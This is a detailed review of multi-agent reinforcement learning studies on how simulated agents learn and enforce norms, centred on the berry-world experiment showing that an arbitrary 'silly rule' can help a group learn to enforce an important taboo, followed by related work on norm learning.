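But the difficulty depends on the learner. Hung and colleagues built an agent that stores memories of what it did. When the agent recalls a memory while predicting a later reward, the algorithm credits part of that reward to the remembered moment. This agent learned to take the key despite the apples. It also solved a task in which every outcome was a loss and the right key led to the smallest loss. That task is closer to avoiding poison.

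*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposed using a language model's prior knowledge to identify which earlier event best explains an outcome. A learner that already knew about slow poisons might suspect the pink berry without a taboo. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, still calls credit assignment the core bottleneck. The no-rules result therefore applies to one fairly simple kind of learner, but the underlying problem is still current.

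Punishment gives that simple learner much better evidence. If another agent hits it 20 steps after it ate a pink berry, it has eaten only about four other berries since. The hit takes away 35 points at once, while the poison takes away 3 at a time. Each hit also removes the mark, so the agent can be hit again after its next pink berry and get the same lesson several times in one episode. This evidence depends on neighbours hitting violators quickly and mostly leaving others alone.

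### What was built in

Köster and colleagues supplied the mark as well as the taboos. The mark is a visible sign of a past act, so an agent can punish a neighbour that ate a pink berry without having seen it do so or knowing that pink berries are forbidden. The punisher only needs to recognise the colour of a marked agent.

Third, they supplied a reason to punish, a reward for hitting a marked agent that they describe as "hefty". Without such a reward, agents soon stop firing, as they do in the no-rules condition, where a hit always loses the punisher 20 points. The reward could stand for the satisfaction people get from punishing wrongdoers or for something they gain by it, as when medieval Icelanders were free to take an outlaw's property. Köster and colleagues suggest that the loss for hitting an unmarked agent could likewise stand for the disapproval people meet when they punish the innocent.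 They didn't model either process.

Agents get no reward for complying with a taboo, and one that walks past a pink berry gives up 4 points, as far as it can tell at that moment. Agents therefore have to learn compliance from being hit. They earn rewards for correct hits as well as for foraging, and a correct hit is worth almost as much as four berries.

The agents started without knowing that berries were food, that the other moving squares were agents, or what the beam did. They had to use the images and their rewards to learn to find food, recognise marked agents, chase and hit them, spare everyone else, and avoid the colours that got them hit.

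Comparing no rules with the important rule tests the taboo, the mark and the reward together, because all three are missing without rules. The comparison between one taboo and two is cleaner, because the conditions differ only in whether a harmless colour also triggers the mark.

### The order in which agents learned

At first, agents acted at random and sometimes fired at neighbours who had done nothing wrong. They soon stopped, because a punisher lost 20 points as soon as it hit an unmarked agent, which made credit assignment very easy. Mistaken hits fell fastest with no rules, where agents only had to learn never to fire, rather than when to fire. Collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards after subtracting points lost through punishment, rose quickly in this period.

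If the mistaken hits had continued, punishment would have taught the agents little, because an agent that had eaten only permitted berries would have been as likely to lose 35 points as one that had eaten a pink berry. The group would also have lost many points, since a hundred mistaken hits in an episode reduce its score by 5,500. That equals the reward from 1,375 healthy berries, and eight agents that each eat a berry every five steps eat only 1,600 berries in an episode. Köster and colleagues think the losses from mistaken hits counteract indiscriminate punishment.

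Correct hits, by contrast, which are hits on marked agents, rose and then fell in both conditions with taboos. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill. As correct hits fell, agents were also eating fewer taboo berries, which left fewer violators to hit, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less inclined to punish.

The researchers needed the count of taboo berries eaten to show that agents had learned to comply. Agents spent steadily less time marked as training went on, but this could happen without any compliance. If enforcers become quicker, they remove each mark sooner, and agents spend less time marked even if they eat as many taboo berries as before.

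In both conditions with taboos, agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents with no rules, whose time poisoned did not fall at all. After the initial learning, groups with either set of taboos also had a higher collective return than groups without rules, even after losing 20 or 55 points to every hit.

One would expect this order from the payoffs. Eating a taboo berry raises an agent's expected reward as long as the risk of being punished is below about 11%, at least if the agent hasn't discovered the poison. The order alone doesn't prove that better enforcement caused the compliance, because many things change at once while agents train. Köster and colleagues tested that causal link separately by comparing populations and examining single agents.

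### One taboo against two

Populations with the silly rule at first ate more taboo berries than those with only the important rule, as one would expect when two of the 24 colours are taboo instead of one. They also punished more. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than populations with one taboo, so on average they ate less than half as many of each forbidden colour. They also spent less time poisoned, and this advantage lasted.

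A group that spends less time poisoned isn't necessarily better off. Köster and colleagues point out in a short conference version of the 2020 paper that agents could avoid poisonous berries by standing still or moving more slowly. They would then go hungry, which time spent poisoned doesn't measure.

*NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out and follow unstated norms, reported a similar result. One standard learning agent completed its task in 100% of episodes on a familiar layout when violations carried no penalty. With a penalty of 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, it completed the task in only 10.7%. The share of episodes in which it both completed the task and kept the norm rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. A second agent, with a different type of network, did only slightly better. The penalties made these agents worse at their task without making them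 reliably compliant. Köster and colleagues' agents had an easier rule to learn, because the forbidden berries were always the same visible colour.

Collective return is a stricter test than time spent poisoned, because it falls if agents forage less or punish more. The reward for punishing can't inflate it, because the target loses the same 35 points that the punisher gains for hitting a marked agent, and the group as a whole is still 20 points worse off.

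A second taboo therefore raises the collective return only if it saves more points by preventing poisoning than the group loses to the extra hits. An effective taboo can do this fairly easily. Preventing the poisoning in the earlier example, in which one agent lost 420 points, would offset the losses from 21 correct hits or seven mistaken ones.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, or time bins, and compared the average collective return of the 15 populations with the important rule and the 15 with the silly rule in each. They treated each population as a single data point, because the agents in it affect one another. The silly rule had a significant advantage in three bins:

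| Time bin (2022 paper) | *t*(28) | *p* | Significant after correction for ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | No |

The correction is needed because running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low *p*-value by chance. They used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a *p*-value has to be below 0.005 to count as significant.

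With 15 populations in each group, the *t*-values correspond to large differences between the two averages, about 1.4 standard deviations in the fourth bin and about 1.2 in the fifth. Both results come from the same 30 populations, so they are not independent. A population that was ahead in the fourth bin would probably still be ahead in the fifth.

The preprint numbers the bins differently, as does the 2021 draft, which has the same three *t*-values but puts the advantage in the third, fourth and fifth bins. The most likely explanation is that the earlier versions counted from zero, as programmers often do. If so, the advantage ran from about 300 million to 600 million steps, and the part that remained significant after correction ended at 500 million. If the earlier numbers are correct as written, all of this happened 100 million steps sooner. Under either numbering, the advantage appeared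 in the middle of training and disappeared well before the end.

Populations with two taboos continued to avoid poison better than the others but no longer earned significantly more. Köster and colleagues suggest two explanations in the draft: keeping up a useless norm reduces earnings, and agents may have avoided poison by imprecise means, such as moving more slowly in general.

Extra punishment of violators is unlikely to explain the worse result. The conference version reports that correct hits also eventually fell to a lower level with two taboos than with one. The remaining possible explanations are mistaken hits, slower foraging and the harmless food that agents no longer ate.

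The uneaten food might be enough to explain it. The silly rule puts one of the 23 harmless colours off limits. If agents did not replace those berries with others, they would lose about 4% of their food. A poisoned agent loses three quarters of its income from berries, so the second taboo would have to reduce the time agents spend poisoned by about six percentage points to make up for the lost food. A reduction that large was easily possible in the middle of training, when populations with one taboo were still eating many pink berries. Once those populations had learned to avoid pink berries too, the remaining difference in time spent poisoned may have been too small.

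A temporary gain would matter more in a group that never finished learning, such as one in which inexperienced agents kept replacing experienced ones. In the experiment, the same 12 agents trained together throughout, so each population went through its middle period only once.

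## Tests of why the extra taboo helps

Köster and colleagues attribute the mid-training advantage of a second taboo to extra practice at punishing, which is the same task whichever taboo a neighbour has broken. Agents have to learn to comply with each taboo separately, because learning to leave pink berries alone doesn't teach an agent to avoid any other forbidden colour.

Practice on the extra violators makes agents punish faster and more reliably, which makes every taboo easier to learn, including the one on poison. When punishment comes quickly, the violator can more easily link the loss to the berry, and it also discounts the loss less. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 35 points weighs about 29 points if it comes 20 steps after the berry, but only 16 if it comes 80 steps after. If violators usually escape punishment, a forbidden berry mostly brings 4 points and only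 occasionally a large loss, so an agent needs to eat many more of them to learn that they are a bad choice.

The experiment assumes that enforcement carries over from one rule to another, because both kinds of violator look the same and a punisher could not learn to enforce only one of the taboos. Human enforcers have a harder task, since someone who can spot a bare head may not know how to tell when a seller gives short weight. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* set out to study whether people's enforcement carries over to unfamiliar violations, which is an open question. In the berry world, researchers could test this by giving the two kinds of violator different colours. If the skill carried over only partly, the benefit of the second taboo should shrink.

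### Larger groups, more colours and slower poison

In their 2020 work, Köster and colleagues repeated the comparison, varying the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The second taboo raised collective return more in larger groups, with more berry types and with longer delays, though the advantage did not grow steadily. The 2022 paper does not report these runs.

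The result for berry types fits the practice account well. If an agent eats 200 berries in an episode and all colours are equally common, it eats about 17 pink berries when there are 12 colours, eight when there are 24 and four when there are 48. With many colours, a group with one taboo therefore has few violators to practise punishing, and a second taboo helps most where practice is scarce. But extra colours also make it harder for an agent to work out which berry led to a hit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

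A longer delay doesn't make violators more common or harder to hit. It also makes each poisoning less harmful, because less of the episode remains when the poison takes effect. The agent in the earlier example, which lost 420 points with a delay of 100 steps, would lose only 300 points with a delay of 300 steps. The second taboo probably helps more at long delays because agents have less need of punishers when the poison acts quickly enough for them to learn from it directly. This pattern shows when a taboo is useful, but it is weak evidence that the second one works by giving agents practice.

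Group size is the hardest of the three to interpret. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents in a crowded world are closer to violators and see more violations and punishments. This would help agents learn to punish whether there is one taboo or two, so it doesn't explain why the gap between the two conditions should widen in larger groups. If anything, a second taboo should add less in a large group, which already has plenty of violators.

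The practice account could still fit the uneven results if the advantage grew with group size and then shrank. This could happen if even two taboos produced too few violators to learn from in a very small group, while a single taboo produced enough in a very large one. The results therefore don't count strongly against the account, but they give it little support unless someone predicts in advance the group size at which the advantage should peak.

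### Early punishment and later poisoning

The 15 populations in each condition trained under identical rules but developed differently, because their networks started with different random weights and their agents had different experiences. Köster and colleagues used these differences to test whether populations that punished more at first were poisoned less later. For each population, they averaged the amount of punishment per episode over the first 200 million training steps and the time spent poisoned over the next 200 million.

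With only the important rule, the correlation between the two measures was −0.79 (*p* = 0.0004), where −1 would put the populations exactly on a falling line and 0 would mean no linear relation. With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39 (*p* = 0.15). This second result could easily be chance, because with 15 data points a correlation must be beyond about ±0.51 to be significant. In their 2021 draft, Köster and colleagues reported it as −0.5 (*p* = 0.057), which is also not significant. They don't explain the change.

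The published correlation is weaker with two taboos (−0.39) than with one (−0.79), but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.11), so it does not show that early punishment matters less with two taboos. The draft also gives a plausible reason for the weaker correlation. Populations with two taboos all punished a lot early on, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the measures hardly varies. For this alone to account for the whole difference, early punishment would have to vary only about a third as much among populations with two taboos as among those with one.

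Another possible reason is that, with two taboos, many punishments are for eating harmless berries, so the total amount of punishment is a poorer measure of how often agents were punished for eating poisonous ones.

Even the strong correlation has more than one explanation. Some populations may have learned faster than others. If their agents learned early to interpret the image and move efficiently, they would catch more violators at first and also learn sooner to avoid pink berries, whether or not the practice helped. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be confounded, since all the agents react to one another. Researchers could test the faster-learning explanation by comparing populations that were equally good at foraging early on.

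Agents also learn from being hit. With one taboo, every correct hit lands on an agent that has eaten a pink berry, so agents in a population with more early hits have more reason to avoid pink berries. This would lower later poisoning even if no agent got better at punishing. The correlation is good evidence that punishment leads to compliance, but the practice account also requires that punishing makes agents better punishers.

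Köster and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between early punishment and later poisoning, despite a likely bias in the opposite direction. A population that eats a lot of poison early gives its members more occasions to punish, and if the habit persists, it will also be poisoned more later. That would make the correlation positive, so the negative result is harder to dismiss.

### One agent in an empty room

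Köster and colleagues used a method from laboratory psychology to find out what individual agents had learned. They saved copies of each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and placed each copy in a small, empty, black room with one object in front of it. The object was a pink berry, the harmless berry that is taboo under the silly rule, one of four permitted berries, or a marked agent. A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or hit the marked agent, or after 30 steps. They repeated each trial 20 times.

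The network did not learn during these trials, so they show what the agent would do at that point in its training. Köster and colleagues measured preference by the length of the trial. They interpreted going straight to a berry as a preference for it, and still being elsewhere after 30 steps as avoidance.

Agents from populations without rules kept approaching the pink berry. Agents from populations with one or two taboos learned to avoid it, and those with two also learned to avoid the harmless forbidden berry. The agents with two taboos avoided the pink berry more strongly than those with one and punished the marked agent more readily.

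These trials rule out some simpler explanations of the group results. In the foraging world, an agent might pass up a pink berry because a neighbour is in the way or because it is busy chasing someone. In the empty room it is alone and cannot be punished, so avoiding the berry must be a learned response to the berry's colour. The permitted berries are a check for general slowness, because a slower agent would take longer to reach them too. The agents had never been in an empty room during training, which suggests that what they learned is fairly robust.

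Köster and colleagues then repeated the correlation with the new measures. Populations whose agents were quick to hit the marked agent in the first 200 million steps were less inclined to eat the pink berry in the next 200 million. The correlation was −0.86 with one taboo (*p* < 0.0001) and −0.46 with two (*p* = 0.085), so again only the first was significant.

The paper presents the trials as an answer to the worry about confounding, but they address it only partly. Testing an agent in an empty room removes its neighbours' influence during the test, but not their influence on what it learned earlier. A population of fast learners would still do well on both measures.

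Köster and colleagues describe the result as a link between an agent's punishing and the same agent's later eating, but each of their 15 data points is an average over 12 agents. Comparing agents within each population in the same trials could help explain the link. Under the practice account, an agent learns to comply because others punish well, and the members of one population all face much the same punishers. If the best punishers within a population were also the first to avoid pink berries, general learning ability would be a likely reason. The researchers should have the data to check this, since they tested every agent separately before averaging.

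The trials also reveal less about punishing than about eating. The objects tested don't include an unmarked agent, so an agent that fired at anyone it met would score as well as one that fired only at violators. The group results make such indiscriminate firing unlikely, because mistaken hits fell early in training. A more serious problem is that the target stands in front of the agent in a small room, which removes most of the chasing. A quick hit therefore shows that the agent recognises a marked neighbour and is ready to fire at it, but shows little about how well it can catch one moving among berries and other agents.

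A more direct measure of that skill would be the average time between eating a forbidden berry and being hit for it. If the extra taboo helps by giving agents practice, this time should fall sooner with two taboos than with one. Köster and colleagues report the total time that agents spent marked, but that total also falls when agents break fewer taboos.

### Skill or willingness

Köster and colleagues set the number of taboos in each population, so they can be confident that the second taboo caused the differences between the two conditions. But they did not control how much each population punished early on. The second taboo led to more early punishment and less poisoning later, but this doesn't prove that the extra punishment reduced the poisoning, because the taboo may have caused each change separately.

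One rival explanation is that the second taboo helps by keeping beginners punishing, even if practice does little to improve their aim. In the earlier example, a beginner that hits neighbours at random loses points under one taboo but gains them under two, so it would learn to stop firing in the first case and keep firing in the second.

In their discussion, Köster and colleagues say their result shows that when more rules give agents opportunities to practise punishing, they learn more quickly that it is rewarded. This description fits both readings. Agents need experience both to learn that an act is rewarded and to learn to perform it well, and the experiment does not separate the two.

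Changing the reward for a correct hit could test whether the second taboo helps by making beginners more willing to fire or by giving them more practice. If *R* is that reward before subtracting the 20 points that the punisher gives up, firing gains points on average when the chance of hitting a marked agent is above 20/*R*. In the example, agents spend about 51% of the time marked with one taboo and 71% with two, so a second taboo turns random hits from a loss into a gain only if *R* is between about 28 and 39 points, a range that includes the actual value of 35. At 45 points, random hits would gain points on average with one taboo or two. If the second taboo still helped at that reward, beginners' willingness to fire could not be the whole reason, and practice would become a more likely explanation.

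In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) criticise models of norms in which the researcher sets the rewards, and they cite the berry papers among their examples. They argue that small changes in the ordering of these rewards may change the results dramatically, and that the modeller usually has little evidence for choosing one set over another. Köster and Joel Leibo worked on both the berry experiment and the critique. The experiment varied group size, berry types and delay, but not the payoffs for punishing.

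### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct way to test whether the second taboo helps by giving agents practice at punishing would be to train them to punish beforehand. Researchers could let agents chase scripted targets that carry the mark, then place them in groups with one taboo or two. If the second taboo helps only by teaching agents to punish well, it should no longer help, and it should leave the group slightly worse off because agents give up harmless food. Researchers could also give different populations different amounts of this training. That would remove the main weakness of the correlations, which is that researchers did not control how much practice agents got.

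It is also unclear whether agents need a second rule or just more violations. Making pink berries twice as common would produce more violators under a single taboo. If those groups did as well as groups with two taboos, the number of rules would not matter in itself. However, the agents would also have more chances to learn about pink berries and would be poisoned sooner. An agent that eats a berry every five steps reaches its first pink one after about 120 steps on average if one berry in 24 is pink, but after about 60 if one in 12 is. Each group would therefore need a comparison group with the same mix of berries but no rules. Alternatively, researchers could keep the berries the same and add a few scripted, marked agents as extra targets.

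Another experiment would replace the silly rule with a second important one. Two colours would be poisonous, and some groups would have a taboo on one of them while others had a taboo on both. Violations of the second taboo would give agents as much practice as violations of a silly rule, and complying with it would also protect them. If the practice is what helps, adding a second important rule should work better than adding a silly one. That result would show that additional rules help agents learn, whether or not the rules are pointless.

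Silly rules might still have an advantage outside the simulation. Köster and colleagues point out in the draft that a group needs some understanding of cause and effect to add an important rule, but can make up a silly one at any time. For example, a group that does not know which foods are poisonous cannot ban a second poison just to train its enforcers.

The experiment also lacks a group with *only* the silly rule. Agents in such a group should become good at punishing and learn to avoid the harmless berry, but keep eating poison, since nobody would punish them for it. If they spent less time poisoned anyway, the cause would be something other than punishment for eating pink berries. For example, they might be moving more slowly or have become wary of all berries.

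Such a group would also allow a good test of whether enforcement skills carry over to a new taboo. Halfway through training, the researchers could make pink berries taboo as well, both in this group and in one that had no rules until then. Both groups would have the same foraging experience and equally little reason to avoid pink berries. If the first group learned the new taboo faster, its training in punishing would be the likely cause.

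No independent team appears to have published a replication of the berry experiment or of any of these comparisons. Köster and colleagues posted online the learning trajectories behind their graphs, which should make some of their results easier to recheck. Their data statement does not mention the simulation code, so another team may have to rebuild the berry world from the paper's description.

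Later researchers have used silly rules mainly to test language models, because an arbitrary rule is unlikely to be in a model's training data. In *NormGym*, a newcomer among scripted agents has to work out which of 50 such rules applies, and sanctions are automatic. Wynn and colleagues made up 48 rules for a debate in which the other participants refuse to share their reasoning with a newcomer who breaks the rule. Newcomers never have to punish anyone in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether an extra rule would make them better at punishing.

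## Agents that learn what is forbidden from public sanctions

In the berry experiment, Köster and colleagues decided which berries were taboo. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the agents decide. In their design, the Classifier Norm Model, each agent watches whom the group punishes, learns to predict these punishments, and earns a small internal reward for punishing in the same cases. Groups of these agents settled on shared rules more often than ordinary learning agents did, although some were rules that no member would have chosen.

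### What the agents observe

The agents can sanction one another by firing a beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, Vinitsky and colleagues count firing as disapproval and not firing as approval, even if the agent doesn't fire because it is busy eating.

A sanction is public if every agent learns of it. After each step, all agents receive a list of the latest opportunities to punish. Each entry records who could have hit whom, whether the potential punisher fired, and what it saw just beforehand. The list works like gossip, or like a database in which self-driving cars record who honked at whom. The agents' rewards and policies stay private.

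The punisher's view is a single image, so the offence has to be visible in it. Agents therefore take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and they can turn grey again when they eat. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate all over its face, whom an adult can scold without having seen the theft. As in the berry experiment, the researchers make past acts visible, but here they don't decide which colours are bad.

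### From a chance hit to a norm

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network separate from its policy. The classifier takes the image from just before an opportunity and outputs *p*, the probability that the agent will fire. Training lowers −log *p* for opportunities that ended in a hit and −log(1 − *p*) for the others.

Hits are rare, so each training batch contains 32 hits and 1,024 non-hits, and the training procedure averages the two sets separately. As a result, the hits count for as much in total as the non-hits. If the only thing that matters in the image is the target's colour, a perfectly trained classifier outputs

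*p* = *h*/(*h* + *n*)

where *h* is the share of hits that landed on agents of that colour and *n* is that colour's share of the non-hits. This is above 0.5 whenever agents of that colour get hit more often than average, even if they seldom get hit.

Suppose that early in training, when agents fire almost at random, half of the agents in range are grey and half are blue. By chance, grey agents get hit at 3% of opportunities and blue agents at 1%. Grey agents then account for 75% of the hits and about 49% of the non-hits, so *p* is 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for blue.

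The internal reward turns this small difference into a rule. An agent gains α for firing when *p* is at least 0.5, loses β for firing when *p* is lower, and gets nothing for not firing. In the planting game described below, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. The policy also receives the classifier's prediction as an input. Agents therefore start to hit grey neighbours more and blue ones less, which makes the pattern clearer in the next batches and the classifiers' predictions more certain.

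The targets then learn to avoid being hit. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps. Grey agents, who have eaten without planting, now have a reason to plant. If agents who plant red are also hit more often than those who plant blue, blue is the safest colour. Before long, most agents plant blue and hit the few who don't.

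Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. After that, the agents can still change their behavior, but not how they classify what the group forbids.

Under this formula, the classifier will nearly always label at least one colour as forbidden, because some colour will have an above-average hit rate unless agents of every colour get hit at exactly the same rate.

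### Two games with more than one good outcome

In the planting game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. A site produces berries faster when more sites share its colour, so a field of one colour yields three times as much as an even mix. Planting takes time and earns nothing, so every agent would rather leave it to others. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

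In the cleaning game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples are meant to grow only if agents clean one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. But the formula in the paper's appendix gives almost the same growth whatever the agents clean, probably because it multiplies by 0.25 where it should divide.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm and could also fire, but had no classifier-based reward. They trained 20 groups in the planting game and 10 in the cleaning game. The agents with the classifier-based reward had a higher collective return in both games, even when that reward was excluded and the points lost to hits were subtracted. The paper shows the returns only as curves, which vary widely between runs.

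In the planting game, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average. A field that is exactly half one colour yields only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as an even mix, so the typical group probably fell well short of the threefold gain. Some groups came close to a single colour, while one went back to planting nothing.

The agents fired about as often as the ordinary agents in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game, so their better results must have come from a change in whom they hit.

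Vinitsky and colleagues then altered the design in three ways, with ten runs of the cleaning game for each:

- When the classifiers never stopped learning, the collective return rose quickly and then fell.
- When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they did better than the ordinary agents but worse than with public sanctions.
- When α and β were both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2, the return was slightly lower but still above that of the ordinary agents.

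The first result points to a weakness in learning norms from sanctions. Once agents stop doing something, nobody gets punished for it, and the classifiers may stop labeling it as forbidden. Alternatively, stray shots at agents who had begun to clean may have trained the classifiers to label cleaning as forbidden. Vinitsky and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Stopping the classifiers' training avoids both problems, but then the group can't learn a new rule when circumstances change.

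None of the three changes shows whether the agents needed the internal reward or only the classifier's output. To find out, researchers could let agents observe the output without rewarding them for acting on it.

### Arbitrary conventions and silly rules

If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. Several groups ended up with mostly blue fields, even though every member would have preferred red or green ones.

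An all-blue field is still much better than a field with no dominant colour. Suppose an even mix yields one berry per minute and agents eat whatever grows. The group then earns at most 1.67 points per minute, even if each agent gets its favourite colour where possible. An all-blue field yields three berries per minute at 1 point each, for a total of 3 points. An all-red field yields about 4.5 points because half of the agents get double points for red berries.

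A rule against planting red in a blue field is arbitrary, since it could just as well have favoured another colour. But it is an important rule, not a silly one in the strict sense, because replanting one of the 384 sites in another colour lowers the whole field's growth by about 0.5%, a loss that all 16 agents share.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses conventions of this kind with the example of two cars approaching a junction. Suppose each driver earns 3 points if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver earns 4 and the other earns 1. Without a signal, in the equilibrium where both drivers follow the same strategy, each stops half the time and earns an average of 2 points. A traffic light that shows one driver red and the other green raises the average to 2.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, and it would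 work equally well if red and green swapped meanings.

The drivers need no sanctions because each does best by obeying as long as the other does, but the planters need them because an agent that never plants can eat what the others have grown.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had little chance to invent a strictly silly rule, because the colours they could see on one another showed what work each had done, and all of that work affected the harvest. Researchers could test for silly rules by giving the agents hats of random colours. Under the formula above, a few chance hits on agents in green hats might be enough for a group to start forbidding green hats.

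### Inferring rules without sanctions

Agents can also learn rules from what others avoid doing. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) placed agents in a world with apples to pick, a river to keep clean and a territory for each agent. A newcomer starts by giving each of 68 possible rules a probability of 5%. It assumes that the others know the rules and pursue their own interests within them.

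The newcomer can work out what a self-interested agent would do with or without each rule, and it uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that each rule is in force. Suppose an agent is four times as likely to walk past an apple on someone else's land if the group forbids taking it. Seeing this once raises the probability of the rule from 5% to 17%, and seeing it five times raises it to 98%. The newcomer obeys any rule that it considers at least 95% likely.

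Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested a newcomer among three experienced agents who followed five rules. Within 300 steps, the newcomer accepted 83% of the real rules on average. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so it obeyed roughly 13 rules instead of five. Some of the false rules came from coincidence. The experienced agents never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer never saw them move about when it was, and inferred that moving was forbidden then. It also tended to miss the rule that farmers must pay cleaners, since farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed.

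Three hundred steps is very few compared with the tens of millions the classifiers took. However, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents start with a list of candidate rules, an accurate model of the world and a method of planning. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents start with images and randomly initialized networks. The comparison shows how much this prior knowledge helps, but it doesn't show that Bayesian learning would be as fast without it.

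The Bayesian agents also have a built-in motive to comply, because they lose 1 point, the value of an apple, when they break a prohibition they believe in. No agent punishes another, so the shared rules are not norms in the sense used here.

Even so, in another experiment, three agents that started without any established rules created their own. The agents tried out candidate rules for 15 steps at a time. When one agent happened to follow a rule, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rule existed and became more likely to follow it too. The groups came to agree on several rules. The printed frequencies make sense only as fractions of the 13 runs. Read that way, a useful rule about cleaning the river emerged in eight runs, and a rule against moving while facing east emerged in six.

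The rule about facing east is pointless, but it is not quite a silly rule, because nobody enforces it and obeying it wastes time. It suggests where silly rules might come from, a question the 2018 model left open. If people assume that others' habits reflect rules, and dislike breaking rules, a meaningless habit can become a rule by accident, and the group could later start punishing violations.

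It is less clear whether such rules would last. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties to clean or pay tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because newcomers seldom saw anyone perform them.

### An altar that announces the rule

In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, an institution such as a court or a council of elders can supply the labels that everyone enforces. *Altared Environments* describes a version of the planting game in which the institution is an "altar", a patch in the centre of the map that displays the approved colour. An agent that steps onto the altar stores that colour in memory.

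The researchers trained groups of 16 agents under three conditions. In all of them, a hit takes 10 points from the target.

- With free sanctioning, the punisher neither gains nor loses points.
- With a hidden rule, the punisher gains 10 points for hitting an agent of any colour but red and loses 10 for hitting a red one.
- With the altar, the payments are the same and the altar shows red.

Agents with free sanctioning never settled on a colour. With either the altar or a hidden rule, more than 95% of the field was red halfway through an episode. Groups with the altar reached this level earlier in training and earned more reward. They also made correct hits increasingly often during training, while agents with a hidden rule largely stopped punishing and left some free-riders unpunished.

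These results clearly show that rewarding agents for punishing the right targets helps a group coordinate. They are weaker evidence that agents read the altar, because it showed red throughout. An agent could learn to punish everyone who wasn't red without looking at it. A better test would change the approved colour between episodes, so that only agents who consulted the altar could know whom to punish. The researchers leave changing rules to future work.

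The measure of reward also includes the points that targets lose but leaves out those that punishers lose and gain. Groups with the altar punished more, so their advantage might be smaller if the measure included the 10 points that a punisher initially loses for each hit.

A group may have several institutions that claim authority. *Normative Modules* (2024) reports that a component designed to identify the authoritative one helped language-model agents do so more quickly.

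### Who has a reason to punish

Most researchers who combine punishment with deep reinforcement learning still define the punishment rules themselves, according to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), a study of punishment in games about contributing to a common good. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents work out what to punish from the harm others do to them.

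Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. If the other agent takes an action to which the network assigns an above-average probability, the first agent treats it as an offence. It punishes worse offences more heavily, and punishes less often if earlier punishment has not worked. Punishing reduces the punisher's reward as much as the target's.

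Tang and colleagues also tested the Classifier Norm Model in a game where two agents collect coins and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The agents with classifiers ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. This can happen because the internal reward depends on whether a sanction matches earlier sanctions, not on whether the punished act did any harm. With only two agents, each supplies about half of the sanctions it learns from. The failure shows a danger in the design, but larger groups may be less prone to it.

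Tang and colleagues' own agents collected 24.6 points in the coin game, but only 0.01 without the network that detects harm. Removing the adjustment for punishment that hadn't worked barely changed the total, from 24.628 to 24.617. But these totals leave out what agents lose by punishing, which the adjustment is supposed to reduce.

Agents that judge acts by the harm to themselves should rarely invent a silly rule, since they have no reason to object to a harmless act. But they also have no shared scheme for classifying acts. Each reacts to its own injuries, like Hadfield and Weingast's buyers before they have a common standard.

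*NormGym* shows that a standard learner may learn little from penalties alone. After a million training steps on a single norm, its agents completed their task without a violation in only 2.0% of episodes on an unfamiliar layout. Even the few agents that had learned which areas to avoid on one map mostly failed on another.

| Study | What the researchers supply | What agents learn | Who rewards punishment |
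| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Visible traces of past acts, a public record of sanctions | What the group punishes, whom to hit, what work to do | The agent's own internal reward |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | 68 candidate rules, a model of the world, a dislike of breaking rules | Which rules others seem to follow | Nobody, as there is no punishment |
| *Altared Environments* | The approved colour, with or without an altar | Whom to hit, what to plant | The environment |
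| Tang and colleagues | A formula for when and how much to punish | Which acts harm them, how to avoid punishment | Nobody, as the formula decides |
| *NormGym* | A hidden norm and automatic penalties | How to avoid penalties | Nobody, as the environment punishes |

Vinitsky and colleagues reward agents for punishing, which Tang and colleagues call unrealistic. But the formula decides whether Tang and colleagues' own agents punish, so those agents can't hold back to protect their own reward. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary learning agents a punishing action that reduced the punisher's reward and let them choose when to use it, the agents didn't learn to use it effectively in the coin game. In the planting game, agents that could sanction without losing reward also failed to coordinate. Learning agents can work out what a group forbids, but in these experiments they enforced it well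 only when researchers had built in a reason to punish or made punishment automatic.

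## Experiments with language-model agents

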